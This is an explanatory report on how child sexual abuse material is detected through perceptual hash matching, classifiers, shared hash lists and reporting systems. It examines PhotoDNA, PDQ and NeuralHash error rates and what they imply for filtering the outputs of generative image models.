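# What child abuse material detection teaches about filtering the outputs of generative AI models

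## What is being filtered and how detection works in outline

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct. US federal law makes it a crime to produce, distribute or possess it. For nearly two decades, online services have searched for CSAM in the files their users upload. At first they compared those files with lists of images that analysts had already confirmed as CSAM, and later they added trained models that classify images that are not on those lists. A company that runs a generative AI model, which makes new images at a user's request, can also check each image before the user receives it. This check is an output filter, and most of the parts available for building one come from the older systems.

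### What counts as CSAM

American statutes still use the older phrase "child pornography", which they define in part as "any visual depiction" of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022), the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that collects reports of such material, prefers "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM) because the phrase names the abuse. The term covers photographs, videos, altered pictures and AI-generated pictures.

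*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) separates wholly synthetic images from partly synthetic ones, which are photographs edited with AI software. It argues that both kinds can harm real children, because a developer may have trained the model on abuse imagery and the result may resemble an identifiable child.

British and American law treat generated images differently. In the UK, a generated image that is indistinguishable from a photograph legally counts as one, according to *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, a review of 2025 data by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline that finds and assesses CSAM. Cartoons and other non-photographic pictures are also illegal, under a separate provision. In the US, the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) explained in August 2026 that an image of an identifiable real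 child falls under the child pornography statutes, while a wholly synthetic image falls under the federal obscenity statute, which applies whether or not the child exists. In one recent case, a federal court dismissed a charge of possessing wholly synthetic images at home but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand. That ruling is of little help to a company that runs an image generator, since its business is much closer to producing and distributing images than to keeping them at home.

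The most important distinction for detection is between known and novel material. Known material consists of images that trained analysts have confirmed as CSAM and added to a list, while novel material is not on any list. A twenty-year-old photograph is still novel if no analyst has come across it, and it becomes known once analysts confirm and list it. Every image is novel when a generative model first produces it.

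Google has estimated that about 90 percent of the imagery it reports is known, according to NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*. Known images are much easier to find than novel ones, so novel material could make up well over a tenth of what is actually on Google's services.

### A list and a score

Services detect known material with perceptual hashes. A hash is a short string of numbers that a program computes from a file. Ordinary cryptographic hashes show only whether two files are identical, but perceptual hashes reflect how a picture looks, so similar-looking pictures get similar strings. The best-known example is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft co-developed. A service computes the hash of each file it checks and compares it with a hash list, a shared database that holds the hashes of known material without the images themselves. If the distance between two hashes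 is within a set limit, called the match threshold, the system treats the two pictures as the same. This method doesn't require software that can recognize new CSAM, because people have already reviewed the material on the list. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list that companies receive, according to the organization's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

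Detecting new material calls for a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort images or text into categories. The classifier scores how likely an item is to belong to a category, and the system flags everything that scores above a cut-off chosen by the operator. A lower cut-off catches more CSAM but also flags more innocent pictures. NCMEC recommends classifiers for images that hashing misses, which are usually those that nobody has yet detected, confirmed and listed. But a score is a prediction about a picture that no analyst may have seen, and NCMEC advises companies to keep some human review whichever tool they use.

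### Four measures of a filter

Suppose a service checks 1,000 images, of which 20 are CSAM and 980 are innocent. The filter catches 18 of the 20 and mistakenly flags 49 of the innocent images.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Innocent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All images | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of checked items that are CSAM (20 of 1,000, or 2 percent). Recall is the share of CSAM items that the system flags (18 of 20, or 90 percent). The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that the system flags (49 of 980, or 5 percent). Precision is the share of flagged items that are CSAM (18 of 67, or about 27 percent).

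People often confuse the last two. A vendor could truthfully advertise this filter as wrong about only 5 percent of innocent images, and nearly three in four of its alarms would still be false. Because the base rate of illegal images is low, a small error rate on the many innocent images produces more alarms than a high detection rate on the few illegal ones. If 200 of the 1,000 images were CSAM, the same filter would flag 180 of them and 40 innocent ones, and its precision would rise to 82 percent. If only one were CSAM, the filter would raise about 50 false alarms and at most one true one. Precision therefore depends on where a filter runs as well as on how good it is, so precision measured on a social network is a poor guide to the same classifier's precision on an image generator's outputs.

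### Who does what

Companies run the hash matching and the classifiers on their own services, remove what they find and report it. In the US those reports go to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC created in 1998 to take reports from companies and the public. NCMEC's staff review and label the files, pick out the most urgent reports (more than 53,000 in 2025) and pass reports to the police. They also maintain the hash list and notify companies that are hosting the material so they can take it down.

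The IWF does a similar job from Britain, but its analysts search for CSAM online in addition to taking reports from the public, which affects its statistics. They add the web addresses and hashes of confirmed material to the IWF's own lists.

Police are responsible for investigation, which in the US means federal agencies and the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. Most of the work falls to police in other countries, because 77 percent of CyberTipline reports in 2025 concerned uploads by users outside the US. NCMEC has law enforcement partners in 170 countries and territories.

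### A duty to report and no duty to search

Federal law requires a US company to report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline once the company becomes aware of it on its service. The *REPORT Act* (2024) strengthened that duty, added online enticement of children and child sex trafficking to what companies must report, and requires them to preserve a report's contents for one year. NAAG notes that these obligations extend to AI companies.

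The Congressional Research Service found in March 2022 that federal law did not require providers to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan for" child abuse material. NCMEC still describes the use of its hash list as voluntary in its report on 2025. By the end of that year, 78 companies had chosen to receive the list.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police therefore usually need a warrant, and courts can exclude evidence from a search that violates the amendment. A private company's search falls outside the amendment unless the company is acting as the government's instrument, an exception the Supreme Court has read broadly. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association*, it applied the amendment to drug tests by private railways that federal rules encouraged but did not require. A law that ordered companies to scan for CSAM, or pushed them hard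 enough towards it, might turn their scans into government searches and put the resulting prosecutions at risk. A duty to report what a company finds in voluntary scans is less likely to do so. In *United States v. Stevenson*, a federal appeals court held that this duty alone did not make the internet provider AOL a government agent when it scanned its users' files.

A company that does not look for child abuse material has little to report. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 of them sent any reports in 2025, and five sent more than three quarters of the total.

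### What the counts measure

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. The companies' reports contained 61.8 million images, videos and other files. About 1.5 million reports had some connection with generative AI, though more than 1.1 million of those came from one Amazon division that had found suspected CSAM in AI training data.

These figures measure only reporting. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns readers not to take them as measures of how common a crime is, how many children have been abused, how many images are online or how many cases police have opened. One reason is that the same material is submitted repeatedly. Of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025, 13.9 million were unique, and only 28 percent of the videos were unique. Imagery of one child has appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million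 times.

Company size also affects the number of reports. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) compares 25 years of CyberTipline totals with the growth of social media. Reports grew linearly over the last decade of that period, largely because the number of user accounts did, and Grimm concludes that the data contradict claims of an "explosion". Meta filed more than 84 percent of all reports in every year from 2019. Grimm's figures stop at 2023, so they don't show how generative AI has affected reports since then.

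The IWF's count of AI-generated images is far smaller, and it rests on analysts' own assessments. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025, a rise of 40 percent. The IWF's own annual review gives 4,586 for 2025, which would make the rise 38 percent. The choice of 2025 as the comparison year matters more than this small discrepancy. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, analysts assessed 15,036 AI-generated images and videos over 2024 and 2025 together, 8,029 of them in 2025. That leaves about 7,000 for 2024, of which only 13 were videos. The number of still images therefore fell by roughly a third in 2025, while videos rose to 3,443. The image count for the first half of 2026 is still high, at nearly twice the 2024 pace, but the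 number of images has not risen steadily.

The IWF cautions that its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and the same must hold for still images. All 8,029 items from 2025 came from 491 reports, so a few large finds can change a year's total. AI-generated images made up only 1 percent of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded that year. Its analysts can count only what somebody has put online, so the totals omit images that stayed on their maker's computer and images that a company's output filter blocked.

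Someone building such a filter would most want to know the base rate of abuse material among the images that a model's users generate. Neither organisation can calculate this from its statistics, because neither knows how many images the models have produced.

### No earlier copy

Hash matching, the detection method that companies have used longest and trust most, needs an earlier copy of an image. The IWF adds realistic generated images to its hash list once its analysts have confirmed them, and any service that uses the list can then recognise copies. This helps a social network on which such an image is spreading, but not a company whose model has just generated a new one, because no analyst has seen that image and no list contains its hash. NAAG likewise warns that hashing was designed to find copies of known CSAM or slight variations on them, and that entirely new images may pass undetected.

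## Matching images that are already known

Hash matching requires a program that turns each picture into a hash and a rule for deciding when two hashes are close enough to count as a match. Three programs show the main ways of computing the hash. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009, Facebook released PDQ in 2019, and Apple presented NeuralHash in 2021. Each discards most of the picture and records a different summary of what remains.

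### From picture to hash

Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's full algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together its likely steps from what its developers have disclosed. The program converts the picture to grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels. It then lays 36 overlapping squares, each six pixels wide, over the small picture and measures how sharply the brightness changes inside each one. Every square yields four numbers, for increases and decreases in brightness across the square and down it. Each number runs from 0 to 255, and higher values may be capped at 255. Together, the 144 numbers form a hash of 1,152 bits. A copy saved at another size or with heavier compression shrinks to almost the same small picture, so its numbers hardly change.

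PDQ describes a picture as a mixture of waves. Broad waves capture gradual shifts between light and dark, and finer ones capture detail. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by researchers from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, outlines the method. The program averages small patches of the picture, then computes a 16-by-16 grid of values for the strength of the wave patterns. It writes a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for the rest, which produces a 256-bit hash. It also gives each picture a quality score, because a nearly uniform picture has too few features for a useful hash. *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (Facebook, 2019) credits an older algorithm, pHash, as the inspiration for PDQ. Anyone can download PDQ, but PhotoDNA requires a licence that Microsoft grants mainly to organisations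 dealing directly with child abuse material.

NeuralHash replaces the fixed rules with a neural network. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021), the network is trained on pairs of images, some made up of a picture and a modified copy and others of two different pictures, until it handles both kinds well. For each new picture, the network produces a row of numbers, which the program reduces to 96 bits. Each bit records which side of a fixed dividing plane the row falls on, so pictures with similar numbers share most or all of their bits. Apple built NeuralHash for a plan to check photos on users' phones. It later withdrew the plan, but the software is still on its devices.

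None of these programs recognises what a picture shows. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives the example that two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may match, while two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not. This largely explains the false matches between portraits of different people and the limits of hashing for newly generated images, both discussed below.

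### Distance and threshold

Hashes made of bits are usually compared by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. Suppose a list holds the 8-bit hash 10110010 and a user uploads a picture with the hash 10110110. The hashes differ only in the sixth position, so their distance is 1. A system with a match threshold of 2 counts this as a match. A system with a threshold of 0, which matches only identical hashes, lets the upload through.

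Raising the threshold catches more altered copies, but it also falsely matches more unrelated images. Of the 256 possible 8-bit hashes, only one is at distance 0 from 10110010, but 9 are within distance 1 and 37 are within distance 2. If an unrelated image is equally likely to get any of the 256 hashes, its chance of a false match is 1/256 at a threshold of 0, 9/256 at a threshold of 1 and 37/256 at a threshold of 2.

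| Match threshold | Chance of matching one listed hash | Chance of matching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 30% |
| 2 | 14% | 79% |

The last column matters as much as the threshold because a service compares each upload with every hash on the list, and each comparison could produce a false match.

Real hashes are long enough to make such accidents much rarer. Two unrelated PDQ hashes differ on average in 128 of their 256 bits, and PDQ's developers recommend a threshold of 30. If the bits were random and independent, a distance of 30 would be more than twelve standard deviations below the average, and two unrelated pictures would almost never come that close. Hashes of real photographs don't behave this way, and the dispute over false matches centres on the difference.

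Dalins and colleagues tested how well PDQ recognises copies, using 225,887 images that police had confirmed as child exploitation material in ten Australian investigations. When they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96 percent of the copies stayed within the threshold for a match, and almost 95 percent kept exactly the same hash. Adding text or moderately reducing the size of the images also had little effect. PDQ recognised fewer copies after heavier alterations, so a service that relies on hashes also needs other checks.

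A PhotoDNA hash is a list of 144 numbers, so researchers usually compare two hashes by Euclidean distance. They subtract each number in one hash from its counterpart in the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Microsoft has not disclosed which distance measure it uses or its threshold, the largest distance that counts as a match. Steinebach recommends a threshold between 150 and 175 as a compromise. At 150, two hashes can match with a typical difference of 12.5 between corresponding numbers, which range from 0 to 255.

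### One in 50 billion

In 2008 Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set requirements for a CSAM hashing technology. It had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds. It could wrongly classify an image as child pornography at most once in 50 billion times, and had to classify such images correctly at least 99 percent of the time. It also could not extract or share identifiable image content.

The figure of one in 50 billion, a target from 2008, was later presented as a result for PhotoDNA, with no published test in between. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference by the KU Leuven cryptographers Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, traces its history. In 2023 the European Commission told the European Parliament that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was at most one in 50 billion, "based on testing". That estimate came from Farid's 2019 testimony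 to the US Congress, which does not explain how it was derived. Steinebach mentions a stronger claim, which he attributes to a study by NCMEC, of less than one false match in a trillion and fewer than 2 percent of copies missed. He suspects that it mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions.

The claim is also ambiguous, because the error rate could be per image or per comparison. A service with a list of 10 million hashes makes 10 million comparisons for each image it checks. If one comparison in 50 billion goes wrong, about one innocent image in 5,000 will match something on the list. If only one image in 50 billion may go wrong, as the 2008 wording implies, the error rate per comparison has to be 10 million times lower.

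In his own tests, Steinebach compared 2,000 photographs with one another, about two million pairs, and found no false matches at any threshold up to 200. He then compared 600 images with a collection of 160,000. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, was a colour photograph and a black-and-white version of it. The next closest, at 221, came from a series of shots taken in quick succession. These are good results, but 98 million comparisons are too few to reveal much about an error that may occur once in billions, and he called the experiments minimal compared with practical use.

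He also measured what share of ordinary copies PhotoDNA recognises. In the test with 2,000 photographs, between 98.6 and 98.8 percent of compressed or resized copies came within a threshold of 150, and 99.55 percent came within 175. In a larger test on 40,000 images, his figures imply rates of 98.3 and 99.2 percent for mildly compressed copies at the same two thresholds. On this evidence, PhotoDNA narrowly misses the 99 percent requirement at 150 and narrowly meets it at 175.

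### The test on faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested the claims on pictures of people, since abuse images often contain faces and so do the photos on most phones. They used CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, and a second collection of pictures without people. Without access to PhotoDNA's internal workings, they ran the pictures through it and measured the distance between every pair of hashes. They then judged whether each close pair showed the same or nearly the same picture, counting doubtful cases in PhotoDNA's favour. The results below are for the unaltered celebrity photographs.

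At a threshold of 150, the portraits produced one false match, between two visibly different pictures whose hashes lay 144 apart. At 175, they produced 32. Earlier research had reported no false matches below 200. The pictures without people produced none at either threshold. The difference at 150 could easily be chance, but the difference at 175 is too large for that. The likely reason is that the portraits resemble one another, much like Ofcom's similar pictures of different hamburgers. Most show one head, facing forwards, in the middle of the frame.

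The collection also contained at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, which the hashes should have matched. PhotoDNA missed 24.1 percent of them at a threshold of 150 and 17.8 percent at 175. These rates are far above the roughly 1 percent that Steinebach measured, and the two cryptographers present them as contradicting earlier claims. But the two tests counted different things. Steinebach made copies of a picture and tested whether PhotoDNA recognised them. The near-duplicates in the celebrity collection include identical files and pictures with a different colour filter, but also separate photographs with very similar poses. Steinebach's own example of two shots taken a second apart lay well outside both thresholds. The 24.1 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many ordinary copies PhotoDNA misses. It does show that a listed image helps little in finding other pictures from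 the same session, which an investigator would badly want to find.

NeuralHash did worse. Among the same unaltered portraits, 12 pairs of different pictures had identical hashes, and the first pair appeared after about 70,000 pictures. An ideal 96-bit hash would produce its first such match after about 280 trillion. The matches occurred because, in portraits, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35 percent or more than 65 percent of the time, and about 14 percent of all pairs of bits were noticeably correlated. In pictures without people, each bit was 1 about half the time. NeuralHash also missed 64.7 percent of the near-duplicates, although the test counted only identical hashes and Apple's documents indicate that its system would have accepted close ones too. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results.

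### How 1,152 bits come to behave like 34

To estimate what would happen at a larger scale, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked how long an ideal hash would have to be to produce the same number of accidental matches. An ideal hash has n independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two pictures match when all n bits agree. The probability that two unrelated pictures match is therefore 1 in 2ⁿ.

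Without the duplicates, the collection holds 197,970 pictures, which form 19.6 billion pairs. An ideal hash of about 34 bits would produce one false match in that many pairs, since 2 to the power of 34.2 is roughly 19.6 billion. Thirty-two false matches come to one in about 610 million pairs, the rate of an ideal hash of about 29 bits.

Some of the loss follows from the definition of effective length, because matching accepts every hash within a threshold of the listed one. Even a perfect 1,152-bit hash would therefore have a shorter effective length. The rest is lost because PhotoDNA's squares overlap, so neighbouring numbers carry some of the same information, and because much of the available range goes unused. Steinebach found that the numbers average about 64, when an even spread over the scale would give 127.5.

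The estimate for 150 is also uncertain because it is based on a single false match. By the usual statistics for rare events, the true rate could be about six times higher or forty times lower. The estimate for 175 is much more reliable, since it is based on 32 false matches.

If the one-in-50-billion claim was about comparisons, these figures put PhotoDNA within a factor of about 2.5 of it at the stricter threshold, even on portraits, and one false match is too little evidence to rule out that it meets the target. At the looser threshold it missed by a factor of about 80. If the claim was about images, PhotoDNA falls far short at both thresholds. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read the claim as being about images, which fits the 2008 wording, and conclude that the real rates are many orders of magnitude higher. An operator who quotes a false match rate should always say whether it is per comparison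 or per image.

### From a pool of pictures to a list

The paper compares every picture in a pool with every other and defines the false positive rate as the share of pictures that wrongly match at least one other. That share grows with the pool, because each added picture gives all the others another chance to match. For a pool of 100 million pictures, the paper estimates a rate of 0.51 percent at a threshold of 150 and 16.1 percent at 175.

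A service compares uploads with a list and never with one another, so the chance that an innocent picture matches depends on the length of the list. More uploads produce more false alarms, but the share of innocent pictures that match stays the same. A reader who takes the 16.1 percent to be the error rate of a service with 100 million uploads will overstate the problem considerably.

The same arithmetic applies to a hash list, with the list's length in place of the pool's size. Against a list of 10 million hashes, an innocent face image has about a 0.05 percent chance of a false match at a threshold of 150 (10 million in 19.6 billion) and about a 1.6 percent chance at 175 (10 million in 610 million). For shorter lists, the chance falls in proportion.

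| Hashes on the list | False matches per million innocent face images, threshold 150 | Same, threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 15 | 490 |
| 1 million | 50 | 1,600 |
| 10 million | 500 | 16,000 |

The length of the lists is hard to determine. Steinebach cites figures for the IWF that range from 300,000 images to 29 million hashes, but the larger figure combines image, video and cryptographic hashes.

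This calculation assumes that listed images resemble innocent portraits as closely as the portraits resemble one another, which is probably false. Celebrity portraits have unusually similar compositions, and an upload can falsely match a listed image only if the two have a similar layout of light and dark. The rates in the table are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a general service. They are most relevant to services with many similar-looking portraits, such as an image generator that people use for headshots.

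### How far the result carries

Nobody outside the organisations that hold CSAM has been able to run this test on real material. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked such organisations for help but had received no positive reply when they submitted their paper. They accept that error rates on real material may be somewhat lower, and that their collection is narrow, with mostly frontal poses and more than 70 percent white faces. Dalins and colleagues, who had access, found that PDQ's bits were less evenly spread on confirmed abuse material than on their other images, and suggested that images of one kind tend to share features. That is the same weakness in a different algorithm, though their test of it did not count false matches.

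The thresholds in use are secret, and the rates of false matches and missed copies depend on them. Raising the threshold from 150 to 175 multiplies false matches by 32 but reduces missed near-duplicates by only about a quarter. Steinebach expects that a service checking billions of images may have to go below his recommended range and miss more copies. The two cryptographers confirm that their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use, but they can't say what threshold any given company uses.

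Deployed systems also do more than compare two hashes. Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. A false match rate for single images cannot refute that claim, because Apple's figure is for whole accounts. Apple engineers have said that an account would need about 30 matching images before the company looked at it. Human reviewers would then have checked the matches.

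The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs Canada's tip line for child exploitation, has defended scanning on similar grounds. Its *EU academic letter response*, a reply to academics who opposed a European scanning law, points out that the critics never say how many false positives would be acceptable. The Centre argues that radar guns and airport scanners also make mistakes, and that societies keep using them with procedures to protect innocent people. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a perfect hash, but it works only if the procedures can handle the number of false matches, and 16,000 per million face images would create a far larger workload than 500.

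There is little evidence from live services. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12 percent after appeals for 2024, and consider this in line with their estimates from the celebrity photographs. The comparison is doubtful, because a rate "after appeals" sounds like the share of Meta's own removals that it later reversed, which would measure precision, while the estimates are shares of innocent images. The two can differ enormously, and Meta's figure also leaves out users who never appealed.

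A correct match identifies a file but doesn't show who posted it. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* describes about 2,300 referrals that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia dropped in 2024 because the account holders were innocent. Someone had hijacked their social media accounts and posted abuse material from them. Automated detection had worked as intended, but a prosecutor still had to read every case before dropping it.

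### What matching does for a generative service

*An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (Farid, 2021), by PhotoDNA's co-developer, describes the purpose of perceptual hashing as limiting the redistribution of harmful content. A company that runs an image generator has three places where someone may be redistributing an old image.

Many generators let users upload a picture to edit, and a hash check on the upload works exactly as it does on a social network. The check should run before the model edits the picture, because the edited version may no longer resemble the original on the hash list closely enough to match. Small companies can use the IWF's *Image Intercept*, a hash-matching tool made for them, instead of building their own.

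Hash matching can also be used on training data. As the CyberTipline figures for 2025 showed, companies find suspected CSAM there in large numbers. Hashing is fast enough for very large collections. Dalins and colleagues, running unoptimised code on a notebook computer, computed most PDQ hashes within about 0.08 seconds each. At that speed, a thousand processes running in parallel would get through a billion images in a day. A false match also does less harm here. If it removes an innocent portrait from a training set, the developer loses one picture out of a billion and nobody comes under suspicion. A developer can therefore use a looser threshold for cleaning data than for anything that leads to a report on a user, where each match needs closer scrutiny.

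Hashing also helps a generative service identify its own outputs when users upload them. Facebook hashes the terrorist propaganda it removes from its platforms so that it can recognise copies. A generative service can likewise hash any output that reviewers have confirmed as CSAM, and check uploads against those hashes in case a user returns with the image and asks for changes.

A hash check will rarely find a true match for a picture the model has just made. The model would have to reproduce a listed image almost exactly, or barely change one that a user uploaded. The tolerance of perceptual hashes doesn't extend to a new picture of the same subject. Even two images generated from the same request can differ in pose, background and framing, and each of these changes the pattern of light and dark that the hash records. False matches would still occur at the usual rate. If the celebrity estimates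 held, comparing a million innocent generated portraits with 10 million listed hashes would raise about 500 false alarms at the stricter threshold, and probably no true ones.

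## Sharing lists and signals between companies

A company that matches uploads against a hash list relies on judgements that others made, often in another country and under that country's law. Few companies could compile such a list themselves, because people have to look at every image and the law restricts who may hold the material. A small number of organisations review the images, and companies have set up several ways to share the results.

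### From a report to a match

When someone reports an abuse image on a website to a national hotline, the site's server may be abroad. The hotline can then pass the record to its counterpart in that country through a system that INHOPE, the international network of hotlines, runs for its members. Hotlines exchanged 4,781,125 suspected records this way in 2025, up from 1,055,210 in 2024, according to INHOPE's *Annual Report*. INHOPE calls this an increase of more than 450 percent, but by these figures it is 353 percent.

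An analyst then decides whether the image is illegal, which depends on whose law applies. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) describes the narrowest common standard, INTERPOL's "baseline". It covers imagery that is illegal across jurisdictions and requires a real child who appears to be under 13. NCMEC applies the wider US federal definition, which protects everyone under 18. An image of a sixteen-year-old can therefore qualify for NCMEC's list but not for one that follows the baseline.

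Analysts usually grade an image as well. NCMEC's labels, for example, cover the type of content and the child's estimated age range. Many companies use a four-grade scheme from the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child exploitation. According to Grimm, a letter shows whether the child has reached puberty, and a number separates sexual acts from other sexual display. A company that receives the grade with the hash can treat the worst material differently from borderline material.

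Once enough analysts agree, the list-keeper computes hashes from the file, often of several kinds, and adds them to its list. NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025, though a single picture can account for several of them. The IWF added 317,101 new images and videos to its list that year (IWF, *Annual Report 2025*). The IWF also makes its PhotoDNA hashes available through NCMEC's platform (IWF, *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*), so a company can use British and American decisions in one place.

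The company downloads the list and checks its uploads against it. When the company reports a match, NCMEC's systems recognise the file, so NCMEC staff don't have to look at the same image again.

### How many analysts must agree

Rottier and her co-authors interviewed 14 experts at seven organisations, including hotlines, police and INTERPOL. Five of the seven run hash databases, and their procedures differ widely. The researchers withheld their names.

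| Organisation | Agreement needed | Can reviewers see earlier votes? | Size of database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three identical votes | No | 2 to 10 million |
| B | Contributors decide | Not specified | 2 to 10 million |
| C | Three votes | Yes | Under 500,000 |
| D | One, two, three or more, depending on the content | Sometimes | 2 to 10 million |
| E | Two votes, formerly three | Yes | Over 10 million |

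Organisation C has a short list because it accepts only severe images of real children under 13. Organisation D requires several reviews when the child looks 14 or older, because age is hardest to judge at those ages. Organisation E dropped the third vote after an internal evaluation found that it added little. Each vote also requires one more person to look at the image, and all 14 experts spoke of the psychological strain.

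Rottier and colleagues then tested how such rules affect agreement between reviewers. The Dutch National Police supplied 2,031 images and videos that one of its experts had already classified, and two more of its reviewers classified them again. For the first 1,000 files, the two could not see earlier votes, and they agreed 89.4 percent of the time. For the rest, they could see the votes, and agreement rose to 97.1 percent. The researchers warn that some of the increase may come from imitation, because a tired or unsure reviewer can copy the vote on the screen.

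They also report that the third vote exposed disagreement over about 8 percent of the files with visible votes, and they treat this as a false positive rate. That overstates what the third vote adds. A third vote can break up an agreed pair only where the second and third reviewers differ, and the two recruited reviewers who always cast those votes differed on only 2.9 percent of these files. In the other cases the first two votes already conflicted, so a two-vote system would also have held the file back. With earlier votes hidden, the third vote could have broken up an agreed pair on up to 10.6 percent of files. A third reviewer therefore adds most at an organisation that hides earlier votes.

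Many disagreements were about age, and others were about context. Under Dutch case law, a picture that looks neutral by itself can count as CSAM if it belongs to a series in which at least one item shows explicit abuse. One reviewer may recognise the series while another sees only a harmless picture. A list entry for such a picture can be legally correct and still confuse the company whose system matches it.

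### An audit of NCMEC's list

NCMEC is the only list-keeper known to have had an outsider check its whole list for accuracy. Concentrix (2024), a company that moderates content for other firms, carried out the audit between October and December 2023. Nine moderators working at an NCMEC office in Rochester, New York, reviewed 325,885 videos and 213,037 images twice each and judged whether each met the federal definition of child pornography.

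The moderators flagged 59 files, about one in every 9,100. Fifty did not meet the definition, five were drawings or animations, two were damaged videos, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 in under five business days. NCMEC had commissioned the audit to show companies what the list contained and to encourage more of them to use it, according to its *Helping Child Survivors* (2024). Concentrix donated the work, worth $300,000.

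The result is good evidence that the list contained few plainly wrong entries, but weaker evidence about borderline ones. Nine people made nearly 1.1 million reviews in about 40 working days, or roughly 3,000 each per day. They spent 40 to 65 percent of their working week on reviewing, which left four to six seconds per file if they worked eight-hour days, and most of the files were videos. The moderators also knew that NCMEC had already judged every file to be CSAM, and their task was to agree or disagree. The Dutch experiment suggests that reviewers agree more readily when they know the earlier verdict.

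### Hashes from victims and hashes of terrorist content

Take It Down, another NCMEC service, is for people who fear that a sexual image of them from before they turned 18 may be online. They compute a hash of the image on their own device, and NCMEC passes the hash to participating platforms. The image never leaves the device. In 2025, people made more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos. StopNCII offers adults the same kind of protection against the sharing of intimate images without consent.

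A teenager is more likely to use a service like Take It Down if it never receives the picture. But this means that no analyst has confirmed what the hash represents, and Take It Down accepts partly nude images that may not amount to CSAM. A platform that finds a match therefore has to look at the image to tell whether it is illegal.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, maintains a similar database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. Agreeing on what to list is harder for terrorism because, as Ofcom notes, it has no single, globally recognised definition. Hash sharing has nevertheless spread to AI developers. Anthropic was among seven companies that joined GIFCT in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). GIFCT also coordinates its members' response to attacks with an online element. It did so 14 times in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

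### Lantern and signals about accounts

Someone banned by one company can open an account with another. Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets companies warn one another by sharing "signals", such as account details, web addresses, hashes and keywords. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case in which Meta shared signals from an investigation into the production and sale of CSAM. The payments company Block used them to find 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases. Block probably could not have identified these accounts from the payments alone.

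By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 members, three of them financial institutions. By volume, it is mainly another shared list, because 96 percent of the 983,602 signals its members shared that year were web addresses and hashes. Only 6,941, or 0.7 percent, were pieces of account information.

Its reported results changed sharply from those in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025).

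| Members' actions on Lantern signals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Images, videos and other content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Members shared more signals, but action against accounts fell by more than two thirds. The Tech Coalition cautions that companies report outcomes voluntarily (26 did so for 2025) and that changes from year to year partly reflect how companies count. It also acknowledges that account signals have declined and that some signals concern activity companies have already dealt with. The published figures do not show how much each factor contributed, but they do show that the number of signals is a poor measure of what Lantern achieves.

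### When an entry is wrong

Rottier and her co-authors warn that one false positive can contaminate detection at every company that uses the same list. Grimm describes the harm a wrong entry did at one company, Discord, in 2023. Tricksters promised Discord users rewards for posting a particular picture, a harmless still of a teenager at a computer. Discord's system automatically closed the accounts of those who posted it, without notice or explanation. The still apparently came from the beginning of a longer clip that was CSAM because of a later part. Discord's safety team had added hashes of the clip to its database, including hashes of the harmless opening. Grimm gives no figure for the accounts closed.

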